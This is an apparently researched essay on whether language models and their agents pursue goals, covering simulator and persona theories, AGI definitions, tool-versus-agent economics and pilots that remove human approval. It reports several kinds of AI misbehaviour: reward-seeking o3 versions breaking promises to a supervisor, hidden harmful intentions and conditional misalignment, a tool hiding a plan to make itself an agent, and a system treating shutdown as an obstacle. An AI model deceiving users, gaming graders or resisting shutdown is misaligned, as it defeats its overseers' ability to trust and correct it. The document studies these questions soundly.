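Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave a finished model a secret instruction to wish the user harm while acting helpfully, and removed any answer that looked suspicious. He then measured the probability that the base model assigned to the remaining answers after a heading describing a secretly harmful assistant, compared with a neutral heading. Using 30 answers at a time, this method distinguished the secretly harmful model from an ordinary one with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is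 guessing. The finished model scored 0.36 when asked to tell them apart. So the base model contained information about the character that the Assistant could not report. But Amram created the hidden intention with a prompt, so the result provides little evidence about goals that long reinforcement learning might produce.

The Assistant can also pick up habits from characters who are not AIs. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responded to an insult with subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite user. In further experiments, it picked up more habits from characters who resembled the Assistant. These results support the idea that the Assistant is one character among others, although the researchers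 note that learning from purely human characters may conflict with the persona selection model.

### Where the simulator view breaks down

A pure simulator should treat the Assistant's preferences as facts about the Assistant that have no bearing on how a coin lands. Marks and colleagues tested this with a text in which a user promises a harmless task if a coin comes up heads and a very harmful one if tails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's words up to the result of the toss, it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across many variants, the finished model favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model stayed near 50%.

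The Assistant's preferences had affected how the model described the world. Something similar happens in fiction. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models play the characters in 40 stories. The models kept each character recognisable but drifted towards flatter, cooler stories that left their tensions unresolved.

Even so, much of the simulator remains. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as though it were part of a programmer's data file instead of writing a poem. This is hard to reconcile with what they call the "shoggoth" view (after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories), in which the network has its own alien goals and merely plays the Assistant. In the opposite view, the "operating system" view, all the goals belong to the characters the network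 simulates.

They also describe a position in between, with an example of deception in which no character lies. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training rewards well-informed answers, but also rewards denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, but the system would still mislead the user, and someone who had studied only the characters would miss the problem.

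Experiments have since shown that a model's character can depend on small cues. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the data was insecure code, the model almost never gave malicious answers to standard test questions. But when the prompt resembled the coding data, 22% of its answers were malicious.

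*RL creates split personas*, a 2026 blog post, proposes that reinforcement learning routinely teaches a model to adopt whichever persona earns reward in a given context. The post offers no new experiments, but if it is right, a model's pleasant character in conversation is poor evidence of how the model will behave on a long programming task.

The most serious difficulty for the simulator view comes from a study of reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and others learned that it rewards honesty. The researchers then gave every copy a task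 that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, "grader rewards completion" | Broke the promise, "grader rewards honesty" |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in the run and 78 points late in it. Next-token training on novels can't explain why this tendency grew during reinforcement learning, though one could still call the result a character, since many people in novels live for an examiner's approval. The argument from fixed text isn't reassuring either, because reinforcement learning scored the model's own output.

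Marks and colleagues think much more reinforcement learning could make personas a less complete explanation. Networks that learn Go from random weights become superhuman without any human characters to draw on, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't need a persona. But Marks and colleagues had the impression that the theory had not become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training. They published that in February 2026, five months before the o3 results.

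## The view that such a model falls short of full AGI

If the goals in a language model's output belong mostly to the characters it simulates, they come and go with the text. Several philosophers and AI researchers think that such a system could do nearly any mental task and still lack something essential to AGI. Their reasons differ, but together they make an argument like this:

1. Full AGI requires autonomy in the strong sense, which means having goals of one's own.
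2. Autonomy in this sense requires lasting learning from experience, motives that persist without anyone restating them, and a standard of success that is the system's own.
3. Next-token training supplies none of these.
4. Next-token training therefore produces a useful system, but not full AGI.

The conclusion covers only a model that has had just next-token training. Extending it to an AGI built from such a model means assuming that neither further training nor the surrounding software will add what is missing. Much of the disagreement depends on this assumption, which is easy to overlook.

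### Whether AGI has to be autonomous

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This seems to support the argument, but the definition doesn't specify the kind of autonomy. An accountant can do valuable work with little supervision while the firm sets all the goals. A system that replaced the accountant would have to act without constant approval and choose its own subgoals, but it wouldn't need goals of its own. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, even classes the charter's position on autonomy as unstated. That is odd given the words "highly autonomous", but fair in that the charter doesn't say which kind of autonomy or how much. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention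 autonomy.

Researchers at Google DeepMind rate capability and autonomy on separate scales. They call a general AI "competent" if it performs as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). An "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. They placed the systems of around 2024 at the lowest level, "emerging". *Defining AI Agents* says this approach judges an AI by what it can do, not how it does it. Their idea of generality includes learning new skills, as a table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) notes, but it doesn't include having goals of one's own.

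Developers can change an agent's autonomy without changing its abilities, as Feng and colleagues point out, which is a good reason to keep the two scales separate. If AGI required a high level of autonomy, a developer could make an AGI no longer count as one by requiring it to get the user's permission before acting. That requirement wouldn't remove autonomy in the strong sense, where a system has its own goals, but OpenAI's charter doesn't support the claim that AGI needs that kind of autonomy.

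In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. They take ten abilities from a well-tested theory of human intelligence, adapt the tests that psychologists use, and give each ability 10% of the score.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
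| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Nothing on this list requires autonomy or motives. Planning counts as part of reasoning, but someone else can supply the goal. The list also includes lasting learning, on which both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a very long context as an expensive workaround that breaks down on tasks requiring days or weeks of accumulated experience. Anthropic now advertises agents that do engineering work for days, so this limit has at least moved. An AI with everything on the list except lasting memory would score 90%, but Hendrycks and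 colleagues would still consider it badly impaired by a form of amnesia.

Other definitions are much stricter. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) reserves "Full AGI" for systems with top scores in both autonomy and generality. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) reserves the label for systems that keep improving themselves without help across many kinds of test.

Aguilera Briones checked how much the choice of definition matters by testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under definitions based purely on performance, failed under definitions like those of DeepMind and of Hendrycks and colleagues, and remained undecided under economic ones like the charter's. One person did all the scoring, but it is plausible that the answer depends on the definition.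 Facts about a model can't settle whether AGI must be autonomous, because people want the word for different purposes. Anyone may reserve it for autonomous systems, but then an AI able to do all the office work in a country might not qualify, and the label would be a poor guide to an AI's effects.

### What makes something an agent

The claim that autonomy has necessary conditions is more substantial, and philosophers have developed it in detail. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) uses three conditions from the "enactive" tradition, which explains minds by starting from living bodies and what they do. The paper's standard example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

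- Individuality: an agent produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings. The bacterium's metabolism builds the membrane that encloses it.
- Normativity: an agent's own existence determines what is good or bad for it. Sugar keeps the bacterium going and poison breaks it down, so they have opposite values for it whether or not anybody is watching.
- Interactional asymmetry: an agent is the source of what it does. The bacterium changes its own course to reach more sugar. A hospital patient whom a nurse feeds also gets what he needs, but he isn't the one acting.

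ChatGPT fails the test of individuality because people and companies build it and keep it running. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard even to identify what the agent would be. The candidates are the text passing through the network, the fixed operations applied to that text, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs.

ChatGPT fails on normativity because nothing is at stake for it. Its developers chose the loss function, and it doesn't break down if it answers badly. Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that such models can often find their own mistakes when asked, but don't notice them otherwise. This observation is out of date, since models trained to reason step by step often correct themselves unprompted. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the habit of checking also came from training that other people designed.

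They are less definite about interactional asymmetry. ChatGPT needs a prompt to start, and it keeps no internal state from one exchange to the next. But its output becomes part of its next input, so it partly shapes what it will respond to, and agent software extends this considerably. They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs so that he can keep acting. This comparison somewhat weakens their argument. If the notes restore his agency, then agency does not strictly require lasting learning inside the head, and a model with good enough notes might have it too. Whether notes are good enough depends on how far models now learn during use.

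Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". It has compressed a vast amount of writing into its weights and, unlike an ordinary library, can use that writing to answer questions in conversation. Its sentences have the structure of purposeful speech because purposeful people wrote the training text, and later training keeps them within bounds that people accept. The purposes belong to the writers and the users. When users feel that they are talking to somebody, part of that impression comes from what they themselves contribute to the conversation.

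By Barandiaran and Almendros's standard, which does not measure ability, ChatGPT is less of an agent than a bacterium. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) would not count the bacterium as an agent either. They base their definition on people and higher animals, but deliberately leave out both life and consciousness. Something is an agent, on their definition, if its actions and goals always depend on, and in turn change, what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the range of ways in which it can act, and its surroundings. A cat meets this definition, since it decides whether to push a glass off the table and its owner learns to expect this from that particular cat. A single-celled organism does not, because it reacts to light the way its species does, whatever has happened to it before.

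Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree with Barandiaran and Almendros that the language models of 2024 were not agents, but the two pairs disagree about what would make such models agents. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest combining a language model with a store of its own past experiences, as in a well-known experiment with simulated villagers, and with modules like Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments. On their account, engineers could add the missing parts. On Barandiaran and Almendros's account, the system would also have to maintain itself and have something to lose, and they doubt that anything like today's models could ever meet some of the strongest requirements, such as a living body. Ruling out an AGI built around a language model therefore requires the more demanding theory of agency, which is also the more controversial one.

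### Arguments from missing parts, 2023 to 2026

Soon after GPT-4 appeared, Ben Goertzel, who had popularised the term "AGI" as the title of a 2005 book of research papers, argued that no amount of gradual improvement would turn such models into human-level AGI with a realistic amount of computing power. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he calls language models "closed-scope" because they can do a huge range of things, but only things the internet already contains examples of. People, by contrast, keep extending the range. Much of what the internet now explains was unknown a century ago.

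He contrasts this with "open-ended intelligence", an idea he takes from the philosopher Weaver. A system with open-ended intelligence preserves itself as an individual while also transforming itself into something beyond what it was, in unpredictable situations. Its goals develop along with it. Most AI training instead uses a fixed measure of success that is separate from the system and set beforehand.

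Goertzel's evidence was largely a list of failures: ChatGPT invented references, solved fewer than half the problems in one test of spatial reasoning, and explained how to solve an equation but then got the example wrong. He thought many of these weaknesses followed from the architecture. Later scores from Hendrycks and colleagues don't fit this view well. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, mathematics rose from 4% to the full 10%, and on-the-spot reasoning from 0% to 7%, although GPT-5 is still a language model at its core. Lasting memory stayed at 0%, which fits his argument much better.

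The idea of a closed scope is also weaker now that more of the training is reinforcement learning, which isn't limited to what people have already written down. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games, found moves that surprised the best players.

Oliveira, Figueiredo and colleagues (2023) made a similar case in *DeepThought*, using a list of ten common marks of agency. They find that a language model by itself clearly lacks five: autonomy, goal-oriented behaviour, persistence, learning, and intent or purpose. They accept that it can sense, adapt, decide and act to a limited degree, by reading and producing text. The main problem is memory, since the weights stay frozen and each new conversation starts with an empty context. They thought even the agent software of the time fell short, because its goals came either from people or from random exploration.

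They then proposed a way to add what was missing. Their design makes the language model one module among several, alongside vision, hearing and a model of the world. A supervisor module selects what to attend to and stores the sequence in long-term memory. A reinforcement learning module is rewarded for actions that improve the world model's predictions, so the system would always have a reason to explore. The design is for a self-motivated system built around a language model, though the paper reports no experiments with it. Goertzel also thought that such models could be a significant part of a human-level AGI. Neither work gives much reason to expect that an AGI containing a language model would remain a tool.

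More recent versions of this view emphasize adaptation. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a self-published monograph, Kriuk (2026) accepts that scale has made models able to handle a very wide range of tasks, but argues that they still need a human to write the prompt, choose the data for further training and decide what the model should look up. Kriuk also argues that a model cannot change its own structure. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-4, cannot become a decision tree (a simple chain of yes-or-no questions) when a problem suits one. In Kriuk's view, truly general systems would also form their own goals.

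The point about structure is weaker than it looks. A language model with access to a computer can write a program that builds a decision tree from the data, just as a person can draw one without their brain turning into one. Agents also choose many of their own searches and write prompts for other agents. The human contribution has shrunk faster than Kriuk suggests, though people still set the overall task.

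This leaves the third premise true in a narrow sense. Next-token training does not enable a model to retain what it learns in use or give it a stake in the outcome, and the motives it teaches belong to characters. But reinforcement learning can put something like a standard of success into the weights. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, late versions of o3 changed their behaviour sharply according to what they had learned about the grader. This standard came from outside the model, but that can't be enough to disqualify it, because evolution also shaped what a bacterium seeks. Whether autonomy needs motives or selection of this kind is a separate question.

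### Why "not AGI" does not mean "safe"

Goertzel concluded from his argument that language models required care over misinformation and some response to economic upheaval, but a quite different sort of policy than would be needed if something close to human-level AGI were at hand. This is reasonable for dangers that depend on what the models lack, but it doesn't follow for other dangers.

In this argument, whether a system counts as full AGI depends on whether it has its own goals, learns from its own life, or sustains itself. How dangerous it is depends on its abilities, what it has access to, and what people ask it to do. If a command shuts down an electricity substation, the lights go out whether or not the system that sent it has goals of its own. Bacteria meet all of Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions, yet some help us digest our food and others kill us, so meeting those conditions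 doesn't determine how dangerous something is.

Hendrycks and colleagues define several types of AI separately from AGI, and these could arrive before or after it. One could engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Another could plan and carry out a complex cyberattack on a power grid or a financial system. A third could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. So an AI might fall short of AGI on their scale, perhaps because of poor hearing or slow reactions, and still be dangerous in the way people usually expect an autonomous machine to be.

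Sublime (2024) partly agrees, arguing in *The AI Race* that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, in part because each has fixed inputs and outputs and learns by optimising a fixed objective. He still thinks the current race is dangerous, because of the models' limitations, the ways people use them and the lack of regulation. But he calls it "absolutely impossible" for a neural network to connect to systems it was not supposed to reach, since its output layer cannot change. This overlooks the agent loop, which can turn tokens from the same fixed set into actions such as booking a train or logging in to a stranger's server.

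Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that a lack of goals could still be a safety feature, because a system that can create its own norms might accept orders but might also revolt. They also describe how a lack of goals makes another danger worse. Rulers and owners have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, resist or rise up. Language models that do the same work remove this check, and do so more reliably if they have no goals of their own.

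## The view that tools will be turned into agents

Even if a language model can't act by itself, people can add software that acts on its output. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016 as a reply to Karnofsky, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that they will do so even if a pure tool would be safer. He argued that businesses whose AI acts by itself will outcompete businesses that have a person approve each step, and that an AI that can act will learn and reason better than one that can't.

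### When approval becomes the slowest step

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. When one part of a process gets faster, the parts that stay slow limit the gain. Suppose an AI takes 60 minutes to draft a contract and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. If the AI becomes s times faster, the total in minutes is

total = 60/s + 10

| Speed of the AI | Drafting | Checking | Total | Share spent on checking |
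|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 min | 10 min | 70 min | 14% |
| 6 times faster | 10 min | 10 min | 20 min | 50% |
| 60 times faster | 1 min | 10 min | 11 min | 91% |

Suppose an AI takes 60 minutes to do a task and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. If the AI becomes 60 times faster, the whole process becomes only 6.4 times faster, and no further improvement to the AI can make it more than 7 times faster. Dropping the check would have saved a seventh of the time at first, but now it would cut the process from 11 minutes to 1. Gwern gives the example of a trading program in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay. Improving the program can at most double its trading speed, while competitors without an overseer don't have that limit.

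The calculation leaves out that the reviewer can check one contract while the AI drafts the next. This helps if nobody is in a hurry, but one reviewer still gets through only six contracts an hour. The calculation also leaves out the mistakes the check catches. If ten minutes of the reviewer's time costs €10, and one contract in 1,000 contains an error that only the reviewer would notice, the check pays for itself when such an error costs more than €10,000. If the AI improves to one such error in 10,000 contracts, the error has to cost more than €100,000.

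Gwern also doubts that human checks will stay useful, and cites "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program. In the 1990s grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players weaker than grandmasters won by letting programs propose moves and choosing well among them. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes just a click on the wrong square. This is a good example, but chess is unusually favourable to the machine, because the program has all the information about the position. A person who reviews a contract may know things about the client that nobody told the AI.

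The essay adds that customers want results more than advice. People who use Google Maps want to be at their destination, ideally without driving there. Gwern also questions whether Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is still a tool. Drivers who follow its routes change the traffic, and data on that traffic goes back to Google, which has a commercial interest in getting people to use the service more. Calling this an agent stretches the word, but drivers who always follow the directions do little to check them.

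Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. However, Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that tools for narrow fields would win out economically.

### Whether agency makes a system more intelligent

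The second argument is more ambitious, because it implies that even someone who only wants good answers should prefer an agent. Suppose engineers want to know at what temperature, between 0 and 1,000 °C, a new ceramic cracks. If they run ten evenly spaced tests and give a program the results, it can narrow the answer down to a range of about 91 degrees. If the program instead chooses each test after seeing the last result, it can start at 500 °C and halve the range every time, which narrows it to 1,000/2¹⁰, or about one degree, after ten tests. The engineers would need 999 evenly spaced tests to narrow it to one degree.

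In problems like this, reducing the error to ε takes a number of tests proportional to 1/ε with a fixed plan, but proportional to log(1/ε) with an adaptive one. Gwern extends the point to everything a program might choose for itself, such as which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on, and how to design the next network. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game contained.

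The essay also gives a short proof. Call the set of behaviours open to a tool T and the set open to an agent A. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so A contains everything in T. Therefore

best performance in A ≥ best performance in T

An agent that can buy train tickets can also just list the trains, so Gwern argues that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool. He assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploring. The argument also compares only the best behaviour available to each, which training may not find. An agent has a larger set of behaviours to search, so a real agent might buy a ticket for the wrong train where a real tool would have listed the right one. The proof also allows a tie, and Gwern grants that a reader could accept it and still think that tools and agents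 are equally intelligent.

A bigger weakness is that many of the choices on Gwern's list happen inside the computation. GPT-4's attention mechanism determines how much weight each part of the text gets, but GPT-4 is still a tool if its answer only appears on a screen. The ceramics program could also stay a tool if it recommended the next test and a technician ran it. So the argument gives good reason to expect capable systems to make many choices of their own, but it is a reason to remove the technician only where waiting for one slows the learning a lot. Gwern's robot arm is such a case, since it can't learn to grip an object without trying a great many movements and building on the ones that nearly work.

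Boaz Barak, who compared GPT models to a forklift, answered that tools and agents will specialise. He accepts that people would lose some of the economic benefits of agents by using only tools, but he disagrees about where an agent's ability comes from. A model that trains on existing text gets a correction at every token, while an agent has to act and then wait for the result. At one second per action, a single agent would need more than 100,000 years to complete a training run of 3.6 trillion steps, the length Barak mentions.

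Simulations and parallel copies shorten the wait, and developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning than they did when he wrote. Even so, companies build their agents roughly as he described, by first training a large predictor and then adding agentic behavior. This doesn't count against the economic argument, because people can "very easily" turn such a predictor into an agent, as a reply to *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* pointed out, and competition pushes them to do it.

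### Whether a tool would recommend becoming an agent

Stuart Armstrong, who had argued that a tool's summary of its plan could mislead the user, also suggested in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool could recommend turning itself into an agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they control, those resources include the AI itself, and the best plans use them well. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the AI, the better this plan is. This step might not be explicit in the plan, which could instead have people consult the AI constantly and always do as it recommends.

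Suppose a shop owner asks an AI tool how to answer every customer's email within an hour without hiring anyone. A sensible answer is "Connect me to your inbox and let me reply."

An obvious objection is that the word "want" assumes the agency the argument is supposed to explain. A tool can rank a plan first without caring whether anyone carries it out. In the discussion below the essay, one critic argued that a tool does nothing by default, so a tool told to do a finite task and stop will stop. The reply was that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still turn it into an agent.

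The reply works only for the modest version of the argument, in which the owner reads the suggestion and decides to follow it. Armstrong also thought the tool might be motivated to hide this part of its plan, depending on how people had programmed its preferences. That motive requires a preference about what happens after the report, which Karnofsky's program doesn't have. A language model might suggest the inbox simply because people have written a lot about automating email.

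Another participant worried that people would turn a tool into an agent through small steps that each seemed sensible at the time. This worry doesn't depend on any assumption about the AI's motives, and it describes the years after GPT-4 fairly well.

### From AutoGPT to commercial agents

Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, a free program called AutoGPT ran the model as an agent. The user typed in a goal, and the model wrote a list of subtasks and worked through them. It often got stuck or repeated itself, but it was evidence of how quickly people would try to build agents.

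Later that year, participants in an online discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, revisited the forecasts. Karnofsky had written in 2012 that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". One participant credited him with roughly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. Another pointed out that ChatGPT interprets requests with a good deal of common sense. Earlier writers had worried that an AI told to fill a cauldron would flood the room to make sure the cauldron was full. The agents people were starting to build did not look much like that, so a forecaster could correctly predict the arrival of agents without correctly predicting how they would misbehave.

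In 2025 the leading AI companies began to sell agents that write software and operate websites. Anthropic made an automated check the default for many users of Claude Code after they had approved nearly every request. This closely fits the economic argument. Gwern had predicted that firms would replace the person in the process even with an AI that was worse in some respects, as long as it was much faster or cheaper. Whether the automated check is worse depends on how well it catches the requests that users would have been right to refuse, which may be few but important. The approval rate doesn't measure that.

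One likely reason agents spread first in software development is that programmers can test an agent's code and undo its changes, so its mistakes usually do less harm than mistakes in a hospital or a court would.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 autonomous agents found it under the mathematicians' direction. The proof shows that a solution to the equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity, a point at which it breaks down, in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the question had been open for roughly 90 years.

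The agents needed about 88 hours. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. At more than eight messages a second, about 85 people would have had to work around the clock to approve every message, spending ten seconds on each. Not all the messages were actions that anyone would want to approve, but there were so many that nobody would run such a project with a person at every step.

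People chose the problem and directed the work, and a machine did the detailed checking. A different OpenAI model took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and to complete the check. Verification made up about 16% of the total time and, unlike human refereeing, it speeds up as computers and models get faster.

The case also complicates the distinction between tools and agents. The system did what Karnofsky wanted from a tool, producing information and leaving people to decide what to do with it, but inside it thousands of agents were choosing their own next steps. Gwern's second argument predicts this sort of case, in which even someone who only wants an answer gets it from agents. The case is weaker evidence that agency made the difference, because OpenAI was also using a much stronger model than before and did not run that model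 without agents for comparison.

### Prescribing in Utah

Medicine is a harder test because no program can verify a prescription the way Lean verifies a proof. In the United States, state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (Perrone 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*), but Utah can waive some of its rules for companies testing new technology. By October 2026, the state had four medical AI pilots (Bruce 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

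One of them lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and 10 to 15 minutes later the app produces a treatment plan. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how the company plans to reduce the physicians' control.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
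|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions seem sensible for a mild treatment, but meeting them would be weak evidence for a riskier one. If a drug seriously harmed 0.6% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of 500 patients would be seriously harmed (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

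An older pilot has moved more slowly than its design suggested. Since January 2026, an AI service called Doctronic has handled renewals of about 190 medicines for chronic conditions. Its physicians approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before they go to a pharmacy, and review the next 1,000 afterwards. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits, and a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request.

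In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician reviewed every refill. This was a fair answer about the first phase, but it could not address the board's concern about the later phases, because the pilot is meant to test whether that review can end.

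In July the company still expected to fully automate refills soon. But from January to September the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests, according to data obtained by journalists and discussed in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The company reports 97% agreement between the AI and human doctors. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns.

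### Where people still approve each action

Approval has lasted longer in medicine than in programming partly because of the law. A company can change its software's default settings whenever it likes, but it needs a waiver to let a machine prescribe medication.

Physicians may also have information that the software lacks. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's licensing board, said that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whose analysis Nonalgorithmic summarises, note that Doctronic's public documents don't show that it can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. The system must pass difficult cases to a physician, but it can't use a blood test to identify them if it doesn't receive the result. Human partners became useless in chess because the program already had all the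 information, but a doctor's review remains valuable as long as the doctor has information that the system lacks.

Liability also matters because it determines whose losses a company counts when it decides whether a check is worth its cost. A physician who renews the wrong medicine could lose their licence, and their insurer may have to pay. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but its terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration for disputes. A company that can leave part of the loss with its patients has a reason to drop the check too early. For the acne pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical or medical harm that the AI's output causes.

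Delay also does fairly little harm in these cases, since a patient with two weeks of tablets left can wait a day for a doctor, but in war it can do serious harm. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones. It also describes how American officials who had promised that a person would always authorise an attack were discussing, by 2019, autonomous weapons that people would audit afterwards.

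## Do today's language-model agents pursue goals?

After ChatGPT turned out to be helpful and rather passive, some people asked when those who had predicted dangerous agents would change their minds. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the passivity was no surprise. He argued that language models showed little sign of wanting anything because they were still bad at long tasks, such as a large engineering project. If they became good at such tasks, he expected them to start wanting things too.

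### Persistence as a kind of wanting

Soares defined wanting by behaviour alone. In this sense, an AI wants an outcome if it achieves it from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A good chess program wants checkmate, because it gets there however the opponent moves. In an example Soares borrowed from Yudkowsky, nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

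A long real-world task brings surprises that no plan covers. To finish it, a system must keep returning to the same target rather than turning to something new at each surprise. This is what Soares means by "wanting", though he admitted that the argument felt almost tautological.

He also made two claims with less argument. The first was that the AI's target may differ from what people trained it for or asked it to do. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet humans invented birth control, because they want things such as good meals and friends, which used to go along with having descendants. The second was that a system good at removing obstacles would treat a person trying to switch it off as another obstacle.

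Critics answered that the software around a model can supply the persistence. Suppose a user asks for help getting to Milan, and a strike cancels the train. The request is still in the context, so the model suggests a coach. The model doesn't need a lasting wish to reach Milan, because at each step it only works out what to do next from the request and the latest setback. Similarly, an employee who thinks only about today's assignment can contribute to a ten-year project if a manager keeps track of the project.

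Soares's defenders replied that the wanting then belongs to the model and the software together, since the combined system does get to Milan despite the strike. This is true on his definition, but the critics' point still matters for safety because a goal that exists only as text in the context is much easier to read, change or delete than a goal in the weights. One defender agreed that an AI that wants only what its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but said it would still count as wanting.

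A later reviewer of the essay found most of it obvious but thought one idea useful: language models' failure to pursue long-term goals by themselves is good news for people worried about safety but bad news for investors who hope for an AI that can found and run a company. Companies are therefore working to change it. The reviewer also pointed out that an agent can have two goals at once, as people do, so a strong enough goal of acting with integrity could outweigh the goal of finishing the task.

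### Measuring goal-directedness

Soares's definition suggests an experiment in which researchers give an agent a goal, put obstacles in its way and count how often it still succeeds. Success depends on ability as well as persistence, so the researchers also need to test the agent's skills separately. Suppose an agent finds a coach to Milan nine times out of ten when a user asks for one. When the user just asks to get to Milan and a strike cancels the train halfway through the booking, the agent finds another way there only three times out of ten. This agent can find a coach but often doesn't do so when the goal requires it.

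*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) tested whether traits like this predict success on harder work. It suggested that persistence, dexterity and adaptability develop before an agent can handle long tasks by itself. The researchers designed simple tests for each trait that a program can generate, then compared models' scores on these tests with their scores on SWE-bench, which measures how well a model fixes real software bugs.

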